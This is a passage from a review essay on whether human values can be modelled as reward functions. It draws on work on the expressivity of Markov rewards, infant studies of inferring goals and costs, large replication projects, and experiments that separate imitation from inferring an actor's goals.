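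Modellers can answer some of these objections one at a time, by letting one person's utility depend on another's, or by assuming that a person whose tastes seem to change is finding out what she liked all along. Tan and colleagues regard these as partial solutions, because both still treat preferences as basic. In their view, people derive preferences from reasons, and those reasons involve concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which carry much more information than "better".

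They propose to model decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, if she can, in a way that depends on the context. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. The woman might judge the two cafés by taste, by price and by loyalty to her colleagues, and give loyalty little weight on a normal day but a great deal during a boycott.

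Tan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Most inverse planning experiments used choices like these. A model that fits how people judge a student looking for lunch may therefore fit much worse when they judge someone deciding whether to emigrate.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) surveys 94 papers by researchers who try to make AI systems respect human values. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation. High figures were likely because the sample came from papers that cite four influential works on training AI with human feedback, a method that normally involves maximising a reward. The survey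 also reports that 53 per cent of the papers treated values as static, but pairs of raters agreed on that question only about half the time. The results are good evidence that these researchers rely on preferences and rewards, but they aren't evidence about whether people's values have that form.

### Asking what someone like me would do

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) propose a theory of behaviour that does without rewards. They start from the observation that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. They think a society holds together because people have ways of settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate, and that its members don't need to share an objective.

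The sequel, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), contrasts two ways of deciding. In the first, a person lists her options, works out their consequences and picks the option with the highest expected value. In the second, she asks herself what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

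Leibo and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions much as a large language model continues a text. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have an even stronger effect, and she would remember it in many other situations involving apples. Her taste, Bob's request and the prohibition all influence her through the same process, and she never converts them into a common unit.

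On this theory, calculating expected value is itself a norm, which economists and engineers learn and enforce. Elsewhere people may do skilled work without it. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania. The experts did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The study suggests that people can reach a good design without working out why it is good. It is weaker evidence of what they value, because a hunter who wants meat above all might still do best to copy his elders.

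Leibo and colleagues also object that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function, so it has trouble with someone who used to prefer rock music and now prefers electronic music. Their theory allows for this shift because it treats a preference as something a person infers from her memories and circumstances, which change.

Their main argument for the theory is its simplicity. They don't deny that incentives affect behaviour, but they think their theory explains everything rewards explain with only one mechanism, while the rival theory needs both a maximising process and a utility function for every context. This comparison seems too generous to their theory. The single mechanism has to contain most of what a person has learned from her culture, and a modeller has to supply that content just as an economist has to supply a utility function. The theory also allows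 people to maximise in one context and follow custom in another, so it needs to specify in advance which to expect. Until it does, it would be hard to design an experiment that favoured one explanation of the woman's walk over the other.

### Two pupils and two late essays

The arguments so far concern people, but other researchers have studied which goals a reward function could express even for an ideal agent. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, or on the state that follows, and not on anything earlier. They found that these rewards cannot express some simple goals.

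Suppose two pupils, Anna and Ben, hand in their essays a day late, and their teacher decides on Anna's first. The teacher doesn't mind whether she accepts or refuses late essays, but she wants to treat both pupils alike. There are two states, "Anna's essay" and "Ben's essay", and two actions, accepting and refusing. Of the four possible policies, she approves of the two with the same action in both states.

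We might try to capture this with the following rewards.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's essay | 3 | 5 |
| Ben's essay | 4 | 2 |

Accepting both essays earns 3 + 4 = 7, and refusing both earns 5 + 2 = 7. But refusing Anna's and accepting Ben's earns 5 + 4 = 9, so a teacher who maximised this reward would treat the pupils differently.

Changing the numbers won't help, because any rewards that make both equal treatments optimal make both unequal ones optimal too. Adding the totals for the two equal treatments uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the totals for the two unequal ones, so the sums must match, as they do here (7 + 7 = 9 + 5). If both equal treatments are optimal, with a total of V each, the unequal treatments also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so each must be exactly V. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks Ben's rewards by the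 same factor in both sums.

Abel and colleagues give a version of this case in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns either version into the other. The teacher's preferences violate the fifth axiom, which doesn't allow an earlier decision to reverse a preference. After accepting Anna's essay, she prefers to accept Ben's, but after refusing Anna's, she prefers to refuse Ben's.

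A similar goal is to keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more varied. These results don't show how often people have such goals, since people don't pick goals at random. Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal may have a matching reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a reward function learned in one environment may not predict behaviour in another.

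The problem disappears when only one policy is acceptable, because a modeller can give the agent a reward of 1 for following the policy and −1 for doing anything else. This makes the weak values claim true of every fixed routine, including a morning walk that the woman takes out of pure habit, but only because the rewards restate the routine as numbers.

### Several values at once

People often care about several things, and a modeller might give each its own reward function. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single reward function can replace several only if the person ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

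Many familiar ways of combining values aren't weighted sums. A parent may judge a plan by how the worse-off of two children fares, so whom to help next depends on who has had less so far. A manager may want as much profit as possible provided safety stays above some minimum. A person may put honesty first and consider comfort only to break ties.

Even an enormous penalty does not give one value strict priority over the others. If the penalty for taking a stranger's cup is 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand risk of taking it lowers expected reward by only 1, so a reward maximiser will accept that risk for a coffee worth 2 more. Raising the penalty to a million only makes the acceptable risk smaller. Someone who gives strict priority to the rule against taking a stranger's cup accepts no such risk, however small, which breaks the continuity axiom. Experiments are needed to tell whether people hold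 ethical constraints in this way.

Skalse and Abate identify two other kinds of goal that a Markov reward usually can't express. One is caution about risk, as when a person prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The other concerns what an agent could have done. For example, an agent told to always be able to return to its starting point can violate that instruction by burning a bridge it would never have crossed.

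These results use a demanding standard, under which a reward function must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate agree that a reward function can always make a single fixed policy optimal, but they defend the stricter standard by arguing that machines seldom find the best policy in a complex environment and need guidance in choosing among the others. The standard also suits people, who use their values to judge which of two poor options is worse.

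### What it costs to rescue the reward function

The simplest way to keep the reward function is to include the past in the state. We can split the state "Ben's essay" into "Ben's essay, after accepting Anna's" and "Ben's essay, after refusing Anna's", and give the teacher a reward of 1 for making the same decision about Ben's essay as about Anna's. Bowling and colleagues show that this always works for anyone who satisfies the first four axioms, provided there is no limit on how much of the past the state can include. The reward for each experience is then the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far.

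But the model may then no longer predict anything. If every possible history has its own rewards, we can't use a person's past choices to predict her next one. Tan and colleagues point out that a utility function could even assign a 1 to exactly the sequence of actions that someone performed, and so "explain" anything she did. To make a testable claim, a modeller has to decide beforehand which parts of the past count. For example, if only the decision about Anna counts, the teacher's answer to Ben should not depend on how she treated a pupil last year.

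A reward machine makes that commitment explicit. It keeps track of the stage a task has reached and gives different rewards at different stages. The teacher's reward machine needs one stage before she decides about Anna and one for each of the two decisions she could make. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce the ranking in Abel and colleagues' two-state case. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can also produce it. But in a predictable environment, linear temporal logic can sort fixed policies only into good and bad, so it can't rank three of them.

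A reward machine with enough stages can store any finite history, so the first problem returns. If it has only a few stages, it implies a limit on memory that psychologists could test. For example, if the teacher forgets what she told Anna and has no other reason to favour one answer, we would expect her to treat Ben the same way only about half the time.

Another option is to keep several rewards instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a list of rewards can pick out any set of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power comes from giving up at least one axiom. The modeller also has to add a rule for what the person does when the rewards conflict, because without one the model makes no prediction in those cases.

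A more ambitious proposal treats goals as programs that produce rewards. Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent games in a simulated room and wrote the games' goals as short programs that score a player's behaviour. Abel and Ho see this as close to Sutton's hypothesis, but with more structure in how goals are represented. Goals written as programs are also easier to combine than behaviours are. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat knows two routes to a big cheese, one passing a small blue cheese on one side and the other passing a small pink cheese on the other side. If the rat averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals first, it can plan a route that collects all three. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) recommends a similar format for inverse reinforcement learning, on the grounds that people build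 their goals out of sub-goals.

A programming language can express almost any scoring rule, including one that just lists what a person has done, so the proposal is testable only if the modeller restricts the vocabulary or favours short programs. A program that rewards the teacher for giving every pupil the same answer is shorter than a long list of rewards for how she treats particular pupils. The shorter program also predicts what she will do when a third pupil hands in an essay late.

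## Whether infants already reason about costs and rewards

Even if people's values are not reward functions, observers may treat them as though they were. Studies of infants help to show whether people have to learn to do this. An adult who sees a woman walk past one café to reach another may have learned, from decades of watching people make choices, that those who go out of their way for something usually choose it again. He could rely on this rule of thumb without thinking about costs or rewards. A ten-month-old has had far less time to learn such a rule and can't ask anyone about their motives. If infants already take effort as a sign of liking, a learned rule is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, since infants see many people fetch things in ten months.

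### What a longer look can mean

Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at events. In a typical study, an infant watches one event repeatedly until she loses interest, and then sees two new events. If infants on average look longer at one of the new events, researchers usually infer that it violated the infants' expectations.

But infants also look longer at things that are visually new. The psychologist Shari Liu and her team analysed about 20 years of studies to separate the effects of novelty and violated expectations, and found that both affect looking, according to OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience group at Johns Hopkins University. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that a long look might also express interest, confusion or preference. They add that many infant measures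 are unreliable, so an infant who looks longer at one event today may not do so tomorrow. Looking times can therefore show what infants tend to expect as a group, but they reveal little about any one infant. The most convincing experiments are those in which visual novelty predicts the opposite result or no difference.

### Goals, efficient paths and effort

In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer at a reach to the same place for the other toy than at a reach to the new place for the original toy. The reach to the new place was the less familiar movement, so the infants seem to have cared more about which toy the person reached for than about where she reached. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when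 a rod touched the toy instead of a hand.

Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally long at both events. This could mean that infants learn about other people's goals by pursuing their own. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) offers evidence against that explanation. After seeing someone reach for the same object in different places, three-month-olds expected her to keep reaching for it, even though they couldn't yet reach for anything themselves.

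Woodward's display is ambiguous in another way. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that someone who picks the bear over the ball may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and that researchers had usually assumed infants think the person wants the bear. The difference matters for learning ethics because a child has to notice what people avoid as well as what they pursue.

Woodward's experiment doesn't show whether infants think about cost, because both toys were equally easy to reach. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), 12-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across. Visual novelty would predict the opposite, because the infants had seen the jump many times and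 had never seen the straight path. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such difference, so they had apparently not come to expect it to take an efficient path.

To infer rewards, an observer has to conclude from a costly action that the actor values the result, which goes beyond expecting efficiency. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested this with 80 infants. In their first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Then the square and the triangle appeared on either side of the character, equally far away and with no barriers, and it went to one of them.

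An adult would expect the character to choose the triangle. If the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 to jump, and the character jumps only when the reward is greater than the cost, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 and the triangle between 2 and 3. The infants looked longer when the character chose the square.

The character had reached each target equally often and made the same pleased sound before each jump. But the higher jumps were also longer and faster, and infants might have responded to that. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore used ramps of different steepness, which let them keep distance and speed the same. Since steeper ramps and higher barriers both make the character climb higher, the third experiment used gaps of different widths. Before it began, the infants saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter.

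| Obstacle | Infants | Seconds looking when it chose the target it had worked less for | Seconds looking when it chose the target it had worked more for | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 0.40 |

If infants had no expectation, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2 to 4 per cent of the time in each experiment. No single result is overwhelming, but the three are consistent, and Liu and colleagues had fixed their sample sizes and analyses in advance. They did not predict a direction for the first experiment because they did not know whether surprised infants would look for a longer or a shorter time. For the other two, they predicted longer looks.

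The infants could not yet perform these jumps and climbs, so they can't have learned the costs by trying them. Liu and colleagues leave open where the ability comes from. Infants might have built it up from lifting their arms, balancing and watching other people, or it may guide their understanding of actions from the beginning. The experiments deal only with physical effort, so they don't show whether infants also count danger and hard thinking as costs, as adults do.

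### Tastes that differ from one's own

Older children can show what they think someone wants by handing it over. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had 159 children aged 14 or 18 months watch a woman taste crackers and raw broccoli. She looked delighted by one food and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for some. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her the food they liked themselves, which was usually the crackers. The 18-month-olds gave her whichever food she had seemed to enjoy, even if it was the broccoli.

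Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman (2010) removed the strong hint given by the adult's face and left children only a pattern of choices. Preschoolers watched a puppet take five toys of the same kind out of a box. That kind made up all, half or only 18 per cent of the toys in the box. The children then had to decide which kind of toy to give the puppet. They were most likely to give it the kind it had taken when that kind was rare in the box. In a second study, 20-month-olds also inferred a person's preferences this way.

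Bayes' rule explains why the contents of the box matter. Suppose the puppet takes five red toys from a large box of red and blue ones. If it doesn't care about colour and half the toys are red, the probability of five reds is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If only 18 per cent are red, it is 0.18⁵, or about one in 5,300. Now suppose the puppet likes red toys more by 2 units of utility and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1, so that each red toy is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be taken as each blue one. The evidence then favours a liking for red over indifference by the following ratios:

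- 1 to 1 if all the toys are red, since any puppet would have taken five red ones;
- about 17 to 1 if half are red;
- about 480 to 1 if 18 per cent are red.

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, used a model of this type, which economists call a logit model, to explain several experiments with children. In the model, a child estimates from each person's choices how much utility that person gets from an object's features. The model's predictions matched children's inferences from samples of toys. It also explained how children learn that someone shares their tastes, and then use that person's opinion to guess whether they will like a toy they can't see.

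Lucas and colleagues use the same model to explain the change between 14 and 18 months. A child who has seen little disagreement can reasonably assume that everyone likes the same things, because this assumption is simpler and lets her use her own tastes to predict other people's. After seeing enough people turn down food she likes, she has good reason to think that tastes differ. The 14-month-olds who handed over crackers may therefore have reasoned sensibly from limited experience.

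These studies support the claim that young children attribute preferences to others, but they don't test whether children weigh preferences against costs, because the two foods took equal effort to eat and the two kinds of toy were equally easy to reach. As with adults, a close fit between the model and children's judgments doesn't show that children do the model's calculation. They could be following a simpler rule, such as "if she keeps picking the rare one, she must like it".

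### Three simpler explanations

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely offer a simpler account, in which infants expect efficient action but attribute no desires. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), they compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the action and its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind. They argue that infants start with explanations of the first kind and later extend them to include mental states.

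This account explains why 12-month-olds look longer at an unnecessary jump, and it can also explain Woodward's result, if getting the bear is the outcome that makes sense of the reach. It explains the experiments by Liu and colleagues less easily. In the final scene both targets were equally easy to reach, so either choice was efficient, yet the infants expected a particular one. Explaining that expectation requires adding the idea that one outcome can be worth more effort than another.

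Infants might still think of that worth as belonging to the triangle rather than to the character's mind. These experiments can't rule that out, because the infants saw only one character. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes a study of 13-month-olds that comes closer to ruling it out. After one person had repeatedly played with the same object, infants looked longer when she reached for a different one. When a new person reached, they looked equally long whichever object she chose, as we would expect if they thought the goal belonged to the first person. The lack of a difference is weak evidence, though, because a new face may also have distracted them.

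Another possibility is that infants learn a link between an actor and an object, much as they might link a spoon with a bowl. Woodward's main result does little to rule this out, since the hand always went to the same toy. A link between a particular person and a particular toy would also explain the 13-month-olds' results. Woodward's rod result is evidence against the simplest version, in which any repeated contact creates a link. The jumping circle is harder to explain this way, because it had only one object to go to and reached it whether or not it jumped. A link between the two gives infants no reason to look longer at the jump.

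The cost experiments are even harder to explain by links, because the character reached both targets equally often. If bigger obstacles created stronger links, infants would have to treat high barriers, steep ramps and wide gaps as alike, and the main thing these share is that they take more effort. Liu and colleagues also compared their computer model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards, or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all the results from their experiments and several earlier ones.

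Even if infants infer how much an actor values a goal from the obstacles it will cross to reach it, they may just rank the goals. The paper claims only "ordinal representations of reward", although Tenenbaum told MIT News that the babies seemed to understand other people's actions in a "sophisticated, quantitative way". An infant who notices that the character jumped the medium barrier for the triangle and not for the square can expect it to choose the triangle without knowing how much more it values the triangle.

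The cost experiments are evidence against the idea that infants rank goals only by how often an actor chooses them. Neither these experiments nor the preschoolers' inferences about toys are evidence against the idea that infants rank goals by the effort an actor puts in. Children became more confident about which kind of toy the puppet preferred as that kind became rarer, but being more confident that it prefers red toys is different from thinking that it likes them much more than the others.

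Researchers could test whether infants know more than how a character ranks two targets by making the preferred one harder to reach in the final scene. Suppose the square is worth 1.5 to the character and the triangle 2.5. If jumping a barrier to reach the triangle costs 0.5, the character should still choose the triangle, for a utility of 2 rather than 1.5. If the jump costs 2, the triangle's utility falls to 0.5, and the character should choose the square. An infant who knows only that the character prefers the triangle has no basis for expecting this switch.

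### Results from larger studies

Most of these experiments tested a few dozen infants in one laboratory. Since 2015 a consortium called ManyBabies has repeated influential infant studies on a much larger scale. McMillan and colleagues report that its first project, in 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song way many adults talk to babies. The next three projects produced null results or the opposite of what the researchers predicted, and two of them tested how infants understand other people.

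*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a repeat of a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, with 1,018 infants from 37 laboratories. In the 2007 study, infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill, while a second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When offered the second and third characters, they preferred the helper. The 2025 analysis included 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who watched a climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. Of those who watched an inanimate object instead, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed detectably from an even split.

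This result weakens the claim that infants in their first year prefer helpers, at least in the hill scene, and so also weakens the idea that the scene reveals an early moral sense. An infant could understand that the climber was trying to reach the top without caring who helped it, so the result doesn't show that infants failed to understand the climber's goal. The study measured which character infants reached for, so it didn't test whether they expect efficient action or infer value from effort.

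The other project concerns beliefs. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds look towards the place where someone with a false belief is about to search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), co-written by two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 children and the original films. Even when the children didn't need to consider a false belief, only about half looked to the right place, so the films could not show whether they understood false beliefs.

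ManyBabies therefore made new films and began with a simpler question, whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. One animated character chases another through a forked tunnel, and viewers tend to look at the exit where they expect the chaser to come out. The films vary in whether the chaser has seen where the other character is hiding.

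The adults looked towards the hiding place more when the chaser knew about it. The toddlers looked towards it in both cases, but more when the chaser did not know. Lucie Zimmer, who worked on the project, thinks the films may have caused this odd result, perhaps because their timing differed or they were too demanding. The project has yet to test false beliefs, but smaller studies give further reason to doubt that toddlers understand them. In *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) followed children from age two to four and found evidence that they predict actions from a person's goals, but mixed evidence that they do so from a person's false beliefs. Grazzani and Conte (2026) found no sign in an eye-tracking study that toddlers understand false beliefs.

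These findings weaken the claim that children under about two and a half predict actions from false beliefs, and they cast some doubt on whether toddlers' predictions take account of ignorance. They challenge the review by Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), which says that infants already reason about goals, knowledge and false beliefs. They also challenge the view that infants can do everything the food-truck study's inverse planning model does, because that model infers beliefs and desires together.

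The findings do not weaken the evidence about goals. The toddlers in the ManyBabies project anticipated that the chaser would go after the other character, and many laboratories have repeated Woodward's result. The claim that infants infer value from cost is less secure. None of the first four ManyBabies projects tested it, so the three experiments with 80 ten-month-olds remain the main evidence.

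## Whether people copy or infer goals when the two lead to different choices

Most experiments so far asked people to judge or predict an actor's behaviour. To test the choice claim, that observers decide what to do themselves by inferring rewards, researchers have to let people watch someone and then make their own choices.

Psychologists distinguish imitation (repeating what the actor did) from emulation (inferring the actor's goal and choosing one's own way to reach it). Usually both lead to the same choice. If the new employee sees his colleague walk to the farther café and then goes there himself, he may have copied her or concluded that its coffee is better, and we couldn't tell which however often we saw him go there.

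Researchers can tell copying from goal inference by giving the actor and the observer different tastes. Suppose the man likes weak coffee and knows that his colleague loves strong coffee. He will go to the farther café if he copies her, but to the corner café if he infers from her detour that the farther one serves strong coffee. Researchers can also change which options are available. Suppose both of them like strong coffee, but the farther café is closed and the man has to choose between two cafés he has never seen her visit. Copying her won't help him choose, but if he has worked out that she wanted strong coffee, he can look for it on the menus.

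### Actors with opposite tastes

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) paired 43 adults with actors whose tastes in food were either similar or opposite to their own. Each participant ranked ten foods, then lay in a brain scanner and watched an actor choose between pairs of foods. Afterwards, the participants correctly identified the actor's preferences. The actors were computer programs, but all the participants believed they were watching people.

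Next, the participant watched the same actor play three slot machines. The machines gave out the same three foods with different probabilities, which the participant didn't know. On two thirds of the trials, the actor chose between two of the machines, and on the rest the participant chose. The actor saw which food came out, but the participant never did, even after their own choices. Participants had a reason to choose well, because one of their choices would determine which food they received at the end.

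Copying the actor with opposite tastes would have given participants the foods they liked least. Participants avoided this mistake and chose their own best machine about equally often whichever actor they had watched. But they could have done this by reversing the actor's choices, without inferring anything about the machines.

Collette and colleagues therefore built this possibility into their imitation model. In the model, every machine starts with a value V of 0.5. Each time the actor chooses a machine, its value moves closer to 1:

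V ← V + α (1 − V)

If the learning rate α is 0.2, one choice raises the value to 0.6 and a second raises it to 0.68. When the participant chooses, the model can reverse the values to a degree that depends on how much the actor's tastes differ from the participant's.

Their inverse reinforcement learning model instead estimates how likely each machine is to give out each food. When the actor chooses one machine over another, the model raises its estimate of how likely the chosen machine is to give foods the actor likes, and of how likely the rejected machine is to give foods the actor dislikes. It then uses these estimates to predict what the participant will choose. With both kinds of actor, it fitted almost every participant's choices better than the imitation model did. It also did better than a model that learns the actor's ranking of the machines without estimating what they give out.

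The two models differ most in what they predict about the middle machine. Suppose an actor values crisps at 3, nuts at 2 and chocolate at 1. Two participants instead value crisps at 1 and chocolate at 3, but one values nuts at 2.8 and the other at 1.2. The table shows how likely three machines are to give each food, and what each machine is worth on average to each person.

| Machine | Crisps | Nuts | Chocolate | Worth to the actor | Worth to the participant who likes nuts | Worth to the participant who doesn't |
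|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.60 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 2.76 | 2.44 |

Reversing the actor's values correctly makes C the best machine and A the worst for both participants. But it puts B halfway between them, although B is nearly as good as C for one participant and nearly as bad as A for the other. In the experiment, participants varied widely in how often they chose the middle machine, and the inverse reinforcement learning model captured this variation much better than reversing the actor's values did.

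Some of the model's advantage may come from its flexibility. Its parameters are meant to describe how participants revise their beliefs, but Collette and colleagues explain that they can also absorb differences in taste. An imitation model with similar freedom over the middle machine might have done better than the one they tested. The raw choices still give the model some independent support. If participants were imperfectly reversing the actor's choices, they should have chosen the best machine less often and the worst more often, with no change for the middle one. After watching the actor with opposite tastes, they instead chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often, with no detectable change for the best.

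The experiment also differs from the usual inverse reinforcement learning problem, in which the observer knows how the world works and has to infer the rewards. Here participants already knew what the actor liked and had to infer what the machines gave out. The results show that people can reason backwards from someone's choices, using a model of how that person chooses, and apply what they learn for their own purposes, but not that they can infer an unknown reward function.

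### Unknown costs on a strange planet

In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) left people to discover the rewards. Seventeen participants steered a robot across a grid on a foreign planet. Squares that looked different could use different amounts of fuel, and one kind was the target, but nobody told the participants the fuel amounts or the target. They saw five demonstrations of the best route from different starting points, then had to find the route that used the least fuel, both on the original map and on a rearranged map where each kind of square used the same amount of fuel as before.

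An inverse reinforcement learning model generally matched the participants' routes better than an imitation model, which predicts a move from the moves made in similar surroundings. On the rearranged maps, the imitation model fit only 19 of 224 routes better. Sixteen of these came from trials with more than seven visual features, where the costs were presumably harder to work out. The comparison was somewhat biased towards inference because the imitation model was worse at the task than the participants were, and a better one might have matched more routes.

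Other evidence is more mixed. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people examples of a program's behaviour and asked them to predict what it would do in other situations. Some people saw the program move around a grid, and others saw it choose drugs in a disguised simulation of HIV treatment. Lage and colleagues expected rewards to be harder to infer in the treatment task, because the effects of each action are harder to see. They concluded that people use inverse reinforcement learning in some contexts and imitation in others. But the participants only predicted the program's actions and made no choices of their own.

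### Whose values the brain tracks

Collette and colleagues used brain scans to test whether participants watching an actor thought about the machines' value to the actor or to themselves. When the actor's tastes are the opposite of the participant's, a machine that is good for the actor is bad for the participant, so brain activity that rises with one value should fall as the other rises.

Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, rose with the chosen machine's value to the actor, whether or not the participant shared the actor's tastes. No region detectably followed the machine's value to the participant during these trials. Participants whose brain activity more closely followed the values of the actor with opposite tastes also tended to choose better for themselves (correlation 0.39).

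An imitator's running tally of the actor's choices would rise and fall similarly, so Collette and colleagues also compared how well the two models explained the activity. The inverse reinforcement learning model explained it better in the front part of the region. Activity around the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain on each side, was greater when that model's estimates changed more.

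The journal's reviewers objected that the original analysis concentrated on small spheres around brain locations from the laboratory's earlier studies. Collette and colleagues replied that their main results also held after a correction for searching the whole brain, and reported those results instead. The scans still show only that brain activity rises and falls with quantities in the model. Another quantity that changes with them, such as the participant's confidence, could produce part of the same pattern.

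### Machines that are out of order

*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) introduces a task in which the actor and the observer want the same thing but often have different options. Participants saw three slot machines, each marked with the proportions of green, blue and red tokens it gave out. On every trial, one machine was out of order. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. The actor always knew which colour it was, but participants had to work it out from the actor's choices.

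Suppose the actor chooses the left-hand machine, which gives 75 per cent green tokens, over one that gives 75 per cent blue. On the participant's turn, the mostly green machine is out of order. Of the two working machines, the one on the left gives 5 per cent green tokens and the one on the right gives 20 per cent. An imitator will choose left again, whereas an emulator will conclude that green is probably valuable and choose right.

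Charpentier and colleagues tested two groups of 30 people in a scanner and preregistered their analysis for the second group. In both groups, the actor's past movements and the colour that could be inferred from them each helped to predict participants' choices. They then compared several models by fitting them to 24 people at a time and predicting the choices of the other six. The table shows the percentage of choices that the best model of each type predicted correctly. Guessing would be correct about 50 per cent of the time.

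| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Imitation only | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| Learning from the colour of the last token | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Shifting between emulation and imitation | 76.5 | 74.9 |

The most successful model mixes the two strategies:

P(choice) = ω P(choice if emulating) + (1 − ω) P(choice if imitating)

The weight ω is the probability of emulating, and it rises when emulation gives more reliable predictions. If an emulator would choose the right-hand machine with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.2, then with a weight of 0.6 the probability of choosing that machine is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

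Charpentier and colleagues expected people to emulate more when the valuable colour changed often, because the actor's movements are then less consistent. They expected more imitation when each machine gave a fairly even mixture of colours, because a choice between machines is then harder to interpret. The average weight on emulation was 0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second when both conditions favoured emulation, and 0.47 and 0.43 when both favoured imitation. People therefore seem to shift moderately between the two strategies without switching completely.

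These weights can't establish on their own that such shifts happen, because the shifts are built into the model that produced them. The model's success in the table doesn't establish it either, because none of the nine registered models used a fixed mixture. Better evidence comes from the two models that each use a single strategy. In both groups, the emulation model fitted better when the machines were easy to interpret, and the imitation model fitted better when the machines were hard to interpret and the valuable colour rarely changed. A fixed mixture doesn't obviously predict this reversal, although it might produce some of it if emulators became less sure of themselves.

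Only some of the first group's brain results were replicated in the second group. The second group again showed activity related to emulation, including signals that followed the reliability of emulation in the left temporoparietal junction and the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the front of the brain. The signals that had followed the reliability of imitation did not reappear. People's choices are good evidence that they imitated as well as emulated, but the scans provide much more information about emulation.

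Participants in this task had to discover what was rewarding, unlike those who already knew the actors' tastes in food. But they knew that the valuable colour was one of three, that it was the same for them as for the actor, and that the actor never made a mistake.

### A mentor who takes the worse boat

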